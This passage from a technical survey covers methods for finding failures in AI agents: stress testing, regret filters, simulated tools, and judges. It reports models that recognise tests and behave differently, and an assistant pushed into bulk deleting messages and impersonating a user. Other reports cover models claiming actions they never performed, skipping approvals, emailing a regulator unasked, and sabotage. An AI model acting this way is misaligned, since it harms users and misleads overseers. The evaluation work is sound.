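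Much of the improvement may come simply from training on relevant tasks. In a fairer comparison, GenEnv did 12.3% better than a generator that wrote new tasks throughout but never learned from the agent's results. On a function-calling benchmark, GenEnv scored 0.458, slightly above the 0.438 from training on 3.3 times as much extra data written in advance by the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The agent's success rate on generated tasks rose from 0.138 and then stayed mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the generator adjusts the difficulty, and they note that the required answers became about 50% longer. Still, some of the initial rise must reflect the agent's own progress.

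Rewarding a generator for hitting a target success rate can reward it for producing faulty tasks, which regret would not do. If the target is 50%, half the tasks in a batch have a wrong answer key, and the agent solves all the others, the generator earns the maximum reward. The regret would be zero, because no agent could do better. GenEnv keeps a run for training if it is well formed and the checker can score it, but these conditions wouldn't catch a wrong key.

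*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.2 to write both the environments and the agents as Python programs, so the agents are ordinary code rather than language models. The two sides play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

1. The model writes several new agents for the latest environment, and the program keeps the one with the highest success rate.
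2. Every agent so far runs in every environment so far, which gives a table of success rates.
3. The program computes the mixture of agents with the best worst-case success rate.
4. The model writes several changed versions of the latest environment, and the program keeps the one where this mixture does worst.

The mixture guards against forgetting. Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time in a maze and 20% of the time in a second maze with locked doors, while another agent succeeds 30% of the time in the first maze and 80% in the second. Using the first agent for 5 runs in 12 and the second for the other 7 gives a success rate of 55% in both mazes. In its worse maze, the first agent alone would succeed only 20% of the time, and the second only 30%.

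Step 4 minimises success rather than maximising regret, so the model could meet this objective by writing impossible environments. Sygkounas and colleagues prevent this by making it use helper functions, written for each domain, that guarantee the environment can be solved. They suggest regret as a possible replacement for these hand-made rules.

On three standard mazes, both the mixture and the latest agent alone succeeded every time. In a simulated town that neither had driven in before, the mixture succeeded in 71% of runs and the latest agent in 62%, but the whole process was repeated only twice, so this gap could easily be chance. There is better evidence that gradually increasing the difficulty matters, because GPT-5.2 consistently failed when asked to write an agent for the hardest environment straight away.

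### Regret as a filter for failures

A tester can use regret without training anything. After a search finds a configuration where the agent fails, a second, stronger agent with the same tools and information runs in it too. The difference between their success rates is an estimate of the regret. With invented figures for the rebooking agent, the result might look like this:

| Configuration | Stronger agent succeeds | Agent under test succeeds | Estimated regret |
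|---|---|---|---|
| Booking system down throughout | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Two Okafors, nothing to tell them apart | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Two Okafors, short list, flight-number lookup works | 95% | 20% | 0.75 |

Only the last configuration exposes a weakness that a better agent wouldn't have. The same reasoning applies to the Super Mario Bros. tests, which compare an agent's reward with the reward a known route earned from the same point. A low estimate is less informative because the stronger agent may share the weakness, in which case the tester would discard a real failure. A planner or a reference solution can sometimes show whether the task was possible.

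The filter doesn't show how often a configuration occurs, because regret is defined without P(x). Dennis and colleagues trace minimax regret to decision theory, where it is a rule for choosing when probabilities are unknown. The levels must still resemble the world where the agent will work, and Jiang and colleagues warn that training won't carry over if they don't. This resemblance is hard to establish for language-model agents. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have good ways to check whether a generated environment is correct, but have done much less work on whether it is faithful to the real one.

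A level can be good for training even if it never occurs in use. Jiang and colleagues trained their agent on tracks drawn with at most 12 control points, too few to reproduce the Formula One circuits in their test. This training still helped the agent on the circuits, but its crash rate on the training tracks would not have shown how often it would crash on the circuits.

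## Keeping the conditions plausible

A search that looks only for failures tends to end up in conditions that no user will meet. Long delays usually do more harm than short ones, and two faults more than one, so a change that raises f(x) often also makes the configuration less ordinary, and the score includes no penalty for that. Strange configurations also far outnumber ordinary ones. Suppose the rebooking agent's environment has ten settings, and ordinary use covers half the range of each. If a search draws each setting uniformly from its range, only about one configuration in 1,000 is ordinary in all ten.

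### Ranges, rules and distances

The simplest way to keep conditions plausible is to give each setting an allowed range. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) tested a self-driving car near a crosswalk, using a search that controlled the pedestrians and the errors in the car's sensors. Limits on acceleration kept the pedestrians from speeding up or changing direction faster than a person could. But each setting was limited separately, so the search could still combine a pedestrian's maximum acceleration with the maximum error in every sensor.

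Rules that link settings exclude some of these combinations. For example, if the rebooking agent's booking system is down, lookups and changes must both fail. In the aircraft simulator that Lee and colleagues used, pilots always obey the collision-avoidance system after a delay of a few seconds, so the search can't cause a collision by making a pilot ignore it. Such rules exclude only the contradictions that a tester has thought of.

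A stricter method is to draw every configuration from the generator that produced the agent's training episodes, as Uesato and colleagues did with their batches of 10,000 starting poses. This also limits how rare the conditions can be, since a pose that occurs once in a million episodes turns up in only about 1% of such batches. For language models, recorded use can replace the generator. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) took real conversations with earlier OpenAI models, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply.

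A tester who wants new configurations can instead penalise distance from recorded traffic. One measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts how many standard deviations a configuration is from the average and allows for settings that rise and fall together. For two settings that are z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from their averages, with a correlation of ρ,

distance = √((z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²))

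Suppose a busy server causes both slow replies and old booking records, so that reply time and record age have a correlation of 0.8. A configuration two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1. One with equally slow replies but records two standard deviations fresher than average has a distance of 6.3 and gets three times the penalty. The measure works badly when traffic falls into separate clusters. If half of all replies take one second and the other half take 30, a 15-second reply is almost exactly average but never occurs.

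### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing makes the probability of the whole run part of the objective. At each step t, the search picks a disturbance xₜ, such as a pilot's turn or a sensor error, and a model gives its probability in the current state sₜ. The starting state and the sequence of disturbances together make up one configuration. Lee and colleagues define the goal as

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(x_T | s_T), subject to the run ending in a failure

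A reinforcement learner does the searching, with the disturbances as its actions. Its reward has three cases:

- At each step before the end, it receives log p(xₜ | sₜ).
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed reward, often zero.
- If the run ends without a failure, it receives −d, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how far the run was from failing.

The step rewards add up to the log probability of the run, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If the penalty for ending without a failure is large enough, every failure scores higher than every run without one, and the most likely failure scores highest. When a run ends without a collision, Corso and colleagues subtract 10,000 plus 1,000 times the final distance between the car and the pedestrian.

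Suppose two configurations lead the rebooking agent to change the wrong booking. In one, a lookup returns another passenger's record, which is a rare fault. In the other, three conditions occur together, each more common than that fault. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Condition | Probability | Log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup returns another passenger's record | 0.005% | −9.9 |
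| Shared surname | 2.1% | −3.9 |
| Short list | 1% | −4.6 |
| Slow reply to the booking change | 10% | −2.3 |

The three common conditions are not independent, because a common surname produces more matches, which makes the list more likely to stop early. If 4.8% of lookups with a common surname return a short list, the second term becomes −3.0 and the total −9.2, so the three conditions together are more likely than the single rare fault, at −9.9. Treating them as independent would give −10.8 and make the rare fault appear more likely. Conditions that stay normal barely change the total, since even the 90% chance of a prompt reply adds only −0.1.

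The same sum can include the chance of failure. If the agent fails in 90% of runs with the wrong record and 60% of runs with the other three conditions, the totals become −10.0 and −9.7, and the order stays the same. A search guided by f(x) alone would choose the condition with the wrong record.

Assuming that disturbances are independent over time causes a similar error. Lee and colleagues assume that each disturbance is independent of earlier ones, given the current state. If 1% of calls time out and the state doesn't include outages, three timeouts in a row have a probability of one in a million. But most of the tool failures that Iannillo and colleagues collected were permanent, and during an outage the second and third timeouts are almost certain. A model of tool faults therefore needs a state that includes whether the server is down.

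### Near misses between aircraft

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A failure was a near mid-air collision, meaning two aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. The miss distance was how close the two aircraft came to each other.

The software was available only as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so the search chose a seed for the simulator's random number generator at each step. It could return to any earlier moment by replaying the same seeds. The search used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible sequences and mostly explores branches that have scored well, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

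A statistical model built from US radar data supplied the starting positions and the pilots' ordinary manoeuvres. The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond, so the aircraft told to climb was now below the other and climbed towards it. The model gave this run a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. This figure can be used to compare similar runs, but it isn't the probability of the event, because manoeuvres vary continuously.

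"Most likely" always means most likely under the model. In some of the failures, an aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues considered these failures even rarer than the model implied, because the simulator left out the effect of the early warning that real pilots get of nearby traffic. In Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, the method found more failures than the alternatives did, and the failures it found were more likely. The likelihoods came from a Gaussian distribution over waypoints and wind, so the result depends on how well that distribution fits real flights.

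In principle, the method also gives an upper limit on the probability of any single failure, because it looks for the most likely one. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scene. They also note that the search can get stuck on a failure that is more likely than similar ones but not the most likely overall, in which case the limit is too low.

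### Likely failures that no driver could avoid

In a test by Corso and colleagues with two cars and two pedestrians, adaptive stress testing found 25 failures, all caused by a pedestrian. In most of them, the first car had stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to it. The cars could not have avoided these failures, and the failures were much alike. The objective explains both problems, because it favors probable failures regardless of who is to blame, and once the search has found one, it gains nothing by finding a different kind.

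For the first problem, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that defines when a situation becomes dangerous and how each party must respond. A collision now counted as a failure only if the car had broken the rules for more than a chosen share of the run. In a simpler test with one pedestrian, the car was not at fault in most of the collisions that the original method found. With the new objective, the car behaved improperly in every collision found, usually for more than a quarter of the run. Some increase was expected because the objective directly rewards improper behaviour, but the examples were also more useful. In one, sensor noise caused the car to drive on when a pedestrian stepped out in front of it.

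To address the second problem, Corso and colleagues added a reward for failures whose paths differed from those already found. In the test with two cars, the 25 failures then included four in which a car came too close to a pedestrian and six in which the second car followed the first too closely. Pedestrians still caused the other 15. They tested the two changes separately and left combining them to future work.

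The rebooking agent could have a similar rule, such as matching the flight number before changing a booking. A wrong change would count as a failure only if the agent skipped the check when the information was available. Like regret, this removes impossible cases, but it needs a written rule instead of a stronger agent.

### Benign is not the same as common

A search can use a radar model to estimate how often aircraft turn. But there is usually no such model for the text that a language-model agent reads, so researchers ask another model or a person whether a condition looks reasonable.

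CONTRA, the search through a personal assistant's settings files, used a separate judge to check whether configurations were benign. The judge looked for direct instructions to take the harmful action and for adversarial tactics such as prompt injection, and rated a configuration benign if it found neither. It rated 91.8% of the successful configurations benign. The 98.5% accuracy against human labels that Nöther and colleagues report is for the other judge, which decides whether the harmful action happened.

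A configuration can be "benign" in this sense however few users have it. In one search, CONTRA got an assistant to delete Slack messages in bulk. It added a recurring clean-up task to one file and, to another, a "Digital Hygiene" principle that treated deletion without confirmation as part of the job. A user might write both, but the study doesn't show how many do. In another search on Slack, the assistant impersonated a user in public channels without any changes to the files. This result is more worrying for ordinary use because it requires only a fresh installation and a suitable request.

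Human ratings also don't measure how often a condition occurs. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) had five people with experience of AI rate each of its test scenarios, and reports an average of 4.10 out of 5 for realism and 3.86 for plausibility. A rater can confirm that two passengers might share a surname, but would need booking records to estimate whether this happens in 2% of bookings or 0.002%.

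### Simulated tools

A believable configuration can still produce a false failure if the simulated tools behave wrongly. Using a language model to imitate tools goes back at least to ToolEmu, by Ruan and colleagues (2024), and CONTRA uses the same approach for some of its tools. People checked the failures that ToolEmu produced. More recent work compares simulators directly with running code or recorded replies.

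*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the complete state of an environment, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked them to predict the reply and the new state. When the call changed nothing, the models got the state right at least 99% of the time. When it did change something, they got the whole state right in only 10% to 23% of cases. A single wrong field, even an unpredictable timestamp, made the answer wrong. The models also ran without extended reasoning.

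The simulator's mistakes are hard to spot from its reply. When a call required at least three changes and the predicted state was wrong, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of cases. A simulated airline could confirm a new flight without releasing the old seat. If the rebooking agent then acted on the wrong seat count, the failure would be the simulator's, not the agent's. Keeping the state in an ordinary database avoids this problem.

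Simulated tools can also return unrealistic error messages. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated tools against 50 recorded interactions with the workplace app Lark, half of which were failures. Simulators built only from the documentation returned generic errors instead of the server's own codes and formats. An agent might recover from the real error but not the generic one, or the reverse.

A simulator can also hide failures. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the same smart-home scenarios in simulation and on real devices. The simulator passed all 240 trials with lights, but a camera recorded 42 failures that lasted less than a second. A check of the final state missed them because the light had settled by then.

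Better information makes simulated replies much harder to tell from real ones. For internal coding sessions at OpenAI, Williams and colleagues gave their simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool replies and read-only access to network services. A second model then judged which of two continuations, one real and one simulated, was the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these aids. The simulator and the judge were both versions of GPT-5.4, so a stronger judge might spot the simulated one more often. The original session also helps the simulator reproduce real service failures, which a failure search needs.

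### When the agent suspects a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own runs, it labelled at least 98.9% of the standard evaluation runs as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. Most of the clues were simple, such as exam-style questions.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to remove such clues from audits, in which one model invents a scenario and plays the environment for another. At each step, the auditing model wrote several versions, and a copy of the model under test criticised them and picked the most realistic. The four tested models had judged an audit more realistic than a real conversation in 1% to 14% of comparisons, and with this method they did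 so in 6% to 26%. Part of the remaining gap comes from the dramatic tasks, but even when audits began with the first message of a real coding session, the best single technique left two of the models below 20%.

Evidence on how suspicion of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that control robots. In hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, since a blatant hazard could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. In one episode, the model suspected a test, decided that it was meant to pour a liquid, and poured it.

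More realistic conditions can also change the kind of failure. In the refined audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues, GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator unasked, while Claude Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it had not performed and skipped required approvals. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite a study of Gemini agents by Lindner and colleagues, in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to almost nothing. That study changed both at once, so realism may explain only part of the drop.

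These studies mostly concern deliberate misconduct. Suspicion probably matters less when the rebooking agent confuses two passengers, because the mistake isn't deliberate. It could still matter if an agent checks its work more carefully when it suspects a test. Some suspicion may also be unavoidable. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that models probably don't yet do many of the high-stakes tasks that evaluators want to test, so the task itself can reveal that it is a test, though rebooking a flight doesn't have this problem.

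### What tight constraints remove

Constraints can also exclude the conditions the search was meant to find. When Lee and colleagues tested three aircraft at once, they found encounters in which all three received instructions to climb at the same rate, so they never separated. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases each one gets conflicting messages from the other two. The developers of both ACAS X and the system it replaces were already working on this fault.

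A strict rule about realistic starting positions would have hidden a real flaw in the coordination. The radar-based model supplied only two-aircraft encounters, so for three aircraft the researchers spaced them evenly on a circle and pointed them all at its centre, an arrangement that is rare in real traffic. Koren and colleagues also warn that simplified scenes can lack the complexity that a rare but important failure requires.

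Recorded traffic has gaps too. If a condition occurs in one booking in 10,000, a log of 10,000 bookings has a 37% chance of not containing it. A log also has no examples of how people will use a tool the agent has just received. Williams and colleagues acknowledge both of these limits of working from past conversations.

Ranking failures by likelihood ignores how much harm they do. Once adaptive stress testing finds a failure, it searches only for likelier ones, whether the passenger loses a seat or misses a funeral. A tester can instead reject impossible configurations, keep rare ones, and estimate how rare each is. Whether a condition is too rare to matter then depends on the harm and on how much the agent is used. An airline that handles a million rebookings a year would encounter a one-in-100,000 condition about ten times a year.

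## Deciding whether a run counts as a failure

After the agent has run in a plausible configuration, the test oracle has to decide whether the agent succeeded. Benchmark designers work out the right answers in advance, but nobody has done this for a newly generated configuration. Software testers call this the oracle problem.

The original task's answer may no longer apply once the search changes the environment. Suppose a passenger asks the rebooking agent for the 3 pm flight, but the search has chosen a configuration where that flight is full, so no agent could book it. The agent could instead offer the 5 pm flight or add the passenger to a waiting list, and the airline might accept either. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) makes the general point that a check on an agent must allow for several acceptable outcomes and still catch real errors.

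Some checks need no answer key. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) describes assertions, which are conditions that every correct run must meet, and metamorphic relations, which compare two related runs. For example, reversing the order of a lookup list shouldn't change whose booking the agent changes. If it does, at least one of the runs was wrong. But an agent that changes the wrong Okafor's booking both times still passes this test. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing reinforcement-learning agents, likewise treats such relations as necessary but not sufficient for correct behaviour.

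### False alarms

Suppose the rebooking agent runs once in each of 1,000 configurations and fails in 2% of them. The oracle catches every failure but also wrongly flags 3% of the other runs.

- Real failures: 20
- False alarms: 3% of 980, or about 29
- Reported failures: about 49

The oracle is right about 97% of the runs, yet about 60% of the failures it reports are false.

A good search reduces this problem by finding more real failures. If the agent really failed in 20% of the configurations, there would be 200 real failures and only 24 false alarms. But the search receives the same reward for a false alarm as for a real failure. If the oracle flags every run that leaves the booking unchanged, the easiest way to get runs flagged is to make every flight full.

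*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a case from the development of Rainbow Teaming, a program that searches for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely. The search found prompts so unusual that the evaluator marked safe responses as unsafe, and the search then kept building on those prompts. The developers replaced the evaluator's score with a judge that compares responses and was harder to fool.

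False alarms also inflate failure rates. If p is the true rate, r is the share of real failures that the oracle catches and a is the share of successful runs that it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = r · p + a · (1 − p)

In the example, the measured rate is 4.9%, although the true rate is 2%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that false alarms cause most of the error when the event is rare. A tester can solve the equation for p, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to do this with error rates measured on human-labelled runs. The estimate is very sensitive to a. If the tester took a to be 4% instead of 3%, the estimated failure rate would be 1%, half the true value. The correction also doesn't show which of the 49 reported failures are false, and a guided search may change the error rates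 as it moves into new conditions.

### Checking whether the task was possible

In *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025) present AIProbe, a tool that uses a planner to separate failures caused by an agent's mistakes from those caused by impossible tasks.

1. Divide the range of each setting into equal bins and sample from every bin, so that the configurations cover the whole range. Generate tasks for each configuration, each with a starting state and a goal.
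2. Give each task to a planner that has the same actions as the agent but works independently of it. The planner estimates how many actions the goal requires, tries random sequences of that length in the simulator, and continues from where they end. If it reaches a failure state, it backs up and tries again.
3. If the planner finds no solution, check with a breadth-first search, which tries every single action, then every pair of actions, and so on.
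4. Run the agent on the solvable tasks and count its failures there as agent errors.

Mehta and colleagues generated 10,000 configurations for each environment and repeated this with ten random seeds. The averages were:

| Environment | Solvable | Impossible | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 9,975 | 25 | 0 |
| Group navigation game | 9,939 | 48 | 13 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | about 7,700 |
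| Lava maze | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 |

In the lava maze, the standard agent solved every solvable task. A tester without a planner to identify unsolvable tasks would have reported 6,815 of them as failures. When Mehta and colleagues removed lava from the agent's model of the maze, the agent failed about 2,138 of the solvable tasks.

They also tested the standard lava agent with CureFuzz, a fuzzer with no such planner. CureFuzz reported about 214,000 failures, but most of these probably came from impossible mazes, since the agent made no errors on AIProbe's solvable tasks.

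The planner had an hour and a half for each configuration but still ran out of time on most Flappy Bird tasks. Treating a timeout as proof that a task is impossible could hide real failures. Failing to find a solution is weaker evidence than finding one, which proves that the task is possible. In a comparison with a 30-minute limit, the planner classified 817 Flappy Bird tasks as impossible, while breadth-first search established this for only 20 and timed out on 8,569. Mehta and colleagues left the two-legged walker out of this analysis because its simulator isn't fully deterministic, which their planner can't handle.

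A planner for the rebooking agent could try sequences of tool calls on a copy of the booking database. But the planner would know the goal and could undo its mistakes. If nothing told the two Okafors apart, it would find the right booking by trial and error, so the tester would wrongly blame the rebooking agent for guessing. A stronger agent with the same information, like those a tester can use to estimate regret, would have to guess too.

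### Testing the checker

When a language model generates tests, it can also write a reference solution for each one, so no planning is needed to show that the task is possible. Huang and colleagues require that this solution passes and that an idle agent fails, but a test that meets both requirements may still be bad. Suppose a checker passes any run that changes a booking under the name Okafor. The reference solution passes and the idle agent fails, but an agent that changes the wrong Okafor's booking also passes.

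To catch such mistakes, a separate model session reads the instructions and the checker. Over 1,451 build rounds, the execution checks rejected 349 candidates and the reviewer rejected 638 more. A candidate can go through up to five rounds, so these aren't all different tests. The most common findings were:

| Reviewer's finding | Rounds | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut earns a pass | 565 | Hides failures |
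| The checker doesn't test the requested outcome | 323 | Verdict may be wrong either way |
| The checker enforces an unstated requirement | 255 | Creates false failures |
| The instructions omit a necessary rule | 220 | Creates false failures |

The review catches much that the execution checks miss, but it isn't enough. The reviewer and the builder use the same model, so they may miss the same errors. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 admitted environments by hand and found that six had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format, such as a check for exact spacing that the instructions didn't specify. With a sample this small, the true share could be between about 15% and 52%. These flaws probably affected the results less than that share suggests, since only 1.9% of 940 classified failures were attributed to formatting and 3.1% to the scaffold.

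Even a direct comparison of databases can go wrong. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) examines the scoring function of τ-bench. The function works out the correct final state by running the reference solution in the agent's database, and it doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. τ-bench reads the agent's result first, so this doesn't affect its own score. But Chen's software scored each run again after the session ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself.

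Chen's software recorded success in 94.3% of 4,320 runs. Replaying the agents' tool calls in a clean database gave a success rate of 65.5%. The correction lowered the agents' scores by between 24 and 34 percentage points and changed which agent ranked first. If Chen's software had scored an agent that did nothing, that agent would have passed the database check, which would have exposed the fault.

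Chen also tested the checks by deliberately breaking the scoring function in 21 ways, on two τ-bench domains and a synthetic one. Eight checks, including the idle agent and the reference solution, detected 54 of the 57 combinations of broken version and domain that behaved measurably differently from the original. The three misses all came from a version that suppressed error messages.

### Language models as judges

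A database check can't show whether an email is honest, so many searches use a language model to judge the run. Nöther and colleagues compared CONTRA's judge with human labels on 200 runs, 100 that the judge had marked as containing the harmful action and 100 that it had cleared. They report that the judge agreed with the human labels on 98.5% of the runs, or all but three.

Accuracy on a balanced sample can be misleading when failures are rare. If a sample contains 100 real failures and 100 successes, and the judge's only errors are flagging three of the successes as failures, its accuracy is 98.5%. But its false alarm rate is 3%, the same as in the example where 29 of 49 reported failures were false.

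CONTRA's sample is instead balanced by the judge's verdicts, with 100 flagged runs and 100 cleared ones. The judge made three errors, so at least 97 of the flagged runs did contain the harmful action, which is reassuring if they resemble the runs that ended searches. The sample is much weaker evidence about missed failures. If all three errors were among the cleared runs, the judge missed the action in 3% of the runs it cleared. CONTRA's unsuccessful searches contain about 120,000 cleared runs, so at that rate the judge would have missed about 3,600 harmful runs, compared with the roughly 620 it found.

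Weighting each verdict by how often the judge gives it across all runs produces a better estimate of the judge's accuracy. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of a task, did this with a sample of 100 runs, half of which its judge had flagged. An expert agreed with 36 of the 50 flags and found no violations in the 50 cleared runs. The judge had therefore cleared only 78% of the harmless runs in the sample. Weighting raised this to 90.5%, because the judge flagged far fewer than half of all runs.

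Judges can be much worse than this. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared several judges with expert labels on web-agent runs. The generative judges, which saw the text of the final page but no screenshots, recognised only 35% to 65% of the successful runs. A failure search that used them would wrongly flag the rest as failures. On phone tasks, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that the best of 30 judges was correct in about 88% to 95% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Judges sometimes marked a successful run as a failure because the agent's change wasn't visible on the screen or appeared only in an earlier screenshot.

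Judges are also poor at detecting false confirmations like the rebooking agent's. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether five models could distinguish real successes from false claims of success on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Even with the full task specification, none had an AUROC above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. Reading the booking database is a much more reliable way to check such a claim.

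A judge can also appear to catch faults it cannot see. *trajectory-judge* (2026) planted faults in correct runs and showed a judge only the user's request and the agent's final reply. For four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs. It flagged the original, correct runs just as often. A tester therefore also needs to run the judge on fault-free versions of the same runs.

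Validation should use runs that were not used to tune the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels on 80% of the cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set.

### The same outcome from different behaviour

A correct verdict that a run failed doesn't identify what the agent did wrong. Suppose the booking system reports a change that it never made, and the agent emails the passenger that the new flight is confirmed. The agent may have reread the booking before sending the email and ignored the old flight still listed there, or it may never have checked. These two mistakes may need different repairs.

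He and colleagues built SSCBench to distinguish these cases. It has 120 cases in τ-bench's airline and retail environments, 30 for each of four faults. One fault moves a return flight to before the outbound flight, one changes the type of payment, one changes an option on an ordered item, and one reports an update as successful without making it. They included a case only if they could show that an agent could see evidence against the false information, using its normal tools, before relying on it. Five models then produced 1,191 runs with faults.

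In all 149 usable runs with the wrong return date, the contradicting evidence was in the same reply, and the agent accepted the false date every time. Results for the missing update were more varied. The main analysis had 141 such runs, and in 101 of them the agent treated the update as done. These 101 runs break down as follows:

- In 17, the agent saw the unchanged reservation before relying on the false report.
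- In 27, it saw the reservation only afterwards.
- In 57, it never saw it.

Only the 17 support a claim that the agent disregarded evidence it already had. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw the evidence in its 30 runs, while GPT-5.6 Luna saw it in time in all 29 of its runs and accepted the false report only once.

The interface also had a large effect. With a cue to reread the reservation, the agent saw the evidence in time in 54 of 115 runs and accepted the false report in 76. When He and colleagues removed the cue, the agent never saw the evidence in time and accepted the false report in all 115 runs. Even with the same case and model, the timing of the evidence changed between repeats in 11 of 89 groups, so a tester has to check it in every run.

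Automated judges did poorly at deciding whether a run had failed. He et al. had people label 120 runs that contained a fault and compared several judges with those labels. One language-model judge, which was given a description of the fault, wrongly flagged 16 of 20 runs in which the agent had not relied on the false information, but only 5 of 32 runs without a fault. It was probably flagging runs because a fault was present, not because of how the agent responded. This is a serious problem for a search that puts a fault in nearly every run.

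### Failures that happen by chance

An agent can also fail by chance in a configuration that is no riskier than any other. Suppose it fails 5% of the time in each of 1,000 configurations. A search that runs each one once will find about 50 failures. Each of those 50 configurations has a 100% failure rate based on its single run, but if the agent runs in all 50 again, it will fail in only two or three. The agent's 5% failure rate is real, but it is no higher in the configurations the search found than in the others.

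Selection bias affects any search that chooses configurations because they failed. CONTRA stops at the first success without repeating it, and Huang and colleagues start from benchmark tasks that the agent failed in a single trial. Including the original failure in the estimate of the failure rate keeps some of the bias. Ten new runs of a configuration with a 5% failure rate produce half a failure on average, so adding the original gives 1.5 failures in 11 runs, or about 14%.

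A tester should therefore estimate the failure probability only from fresh runs, as Rutherford and colleagues did for the levels where their agents scored worst. The number of fresh runs that must fail also matters. If one failure in ten is enough, about 20 of the 50 chance failures will be counted as reproducible. Requiring at least two failures in three fresh runs works much better, for example with a mixture of 990 ordinary configurations and 10 risky ones.

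| Failure probability | Configurations | Fail the first run | Also fail at least two of three fresh runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 990 | about 50 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | about 7 |

The first runs produce about 58 failures, but only eight come from the risky configurations. Repeating all 58 three times takes 174 more runs and removes nearly all the chance failures. The stricter rule would also discard most configurations where the agent fails 20% of the time, so a tester who cares about those needs more fresh runs.

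Rerunning a task can't correct a faulty oracle. An impossible task, or one with an unstated requirement, may fail every time, so its failures will look more reproducible than most real ones.

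## Whether guided search beats random sampling

Guided search takes more work to set up than random sampling, so it has to find failures in fewer runs to be worth using. How many runs it can save depends mainly on how often the agent fails.

### The most a search can save

If an agent fails with probability p on each run, random sampling takes 1/p runs on average to find the first failure. For an agent that fails once in five runs, even a perfect search saves only four runs on average. But if the agent fails once in 110,000 runs, like the simulated humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested, a good search can avoid nearly all of those runs.

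The fastest possible search keeps running the agent in its riskiest configuration. If f_max is the failure probability there, this takes 1/f_max runs on average, so the speed-up has a limit:

speed-up ≤ f_max / p

In the invented figures for the rebooking agent, a randomly sampled run has a 0.367% chance of failing (p), and the riskiest configuration fails 80% of the time. Random sampling therefore takes about 272 runs on average to find a failure, and the fastest possible search takes 1.25, so no search can be more than 218 times as fast as random sampling. If p were 20%, no search could be more than 5 times as fast, even if the riskiest configuration failed every time.

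A real search may fall far short of this limit. Guided search could help most when failures are rare, but that is also when it has the least information to work with, because nearly every run passes.

### Three ways to keep score

Studies measure the benefit of guidance by the number of runs to the first failure, the number of failures within a budget, or the number of distinct failure groups within a budget. Guided search can beat random sampling on one of these measures and lose on another. Suppose each of the four configurations in the invented figures produces its own group of failures, and a search starts in the rebooking agent's riskiest configuration and never leaves it. On average, this search will reach its first failure sooner and find more failures than random sampling, but it will find only one group, while random sampling can find all four.

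| Yardstick | Search that stays in the riskiest configuration | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Average runs to first failure | 1.25 | 272 |
| Failures in 1,000 runs | 800 | 3.7 |
| Failure groups found in 1,000 runs | 1 | 2.4 |

The search finds over 200 times as many failures but fewer kinds.

The first measure suits a tester who only wants to know whether the agent can fail. The number of groups, or distinct failure modes, matters more to someone who has to repair the agent. Huang and colleagues define the aim of their search as maximizing this number within a budget that covers building and checking the tests. They require every search in a comparison to use the same grouping settings.

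### Large gains when failures are rare

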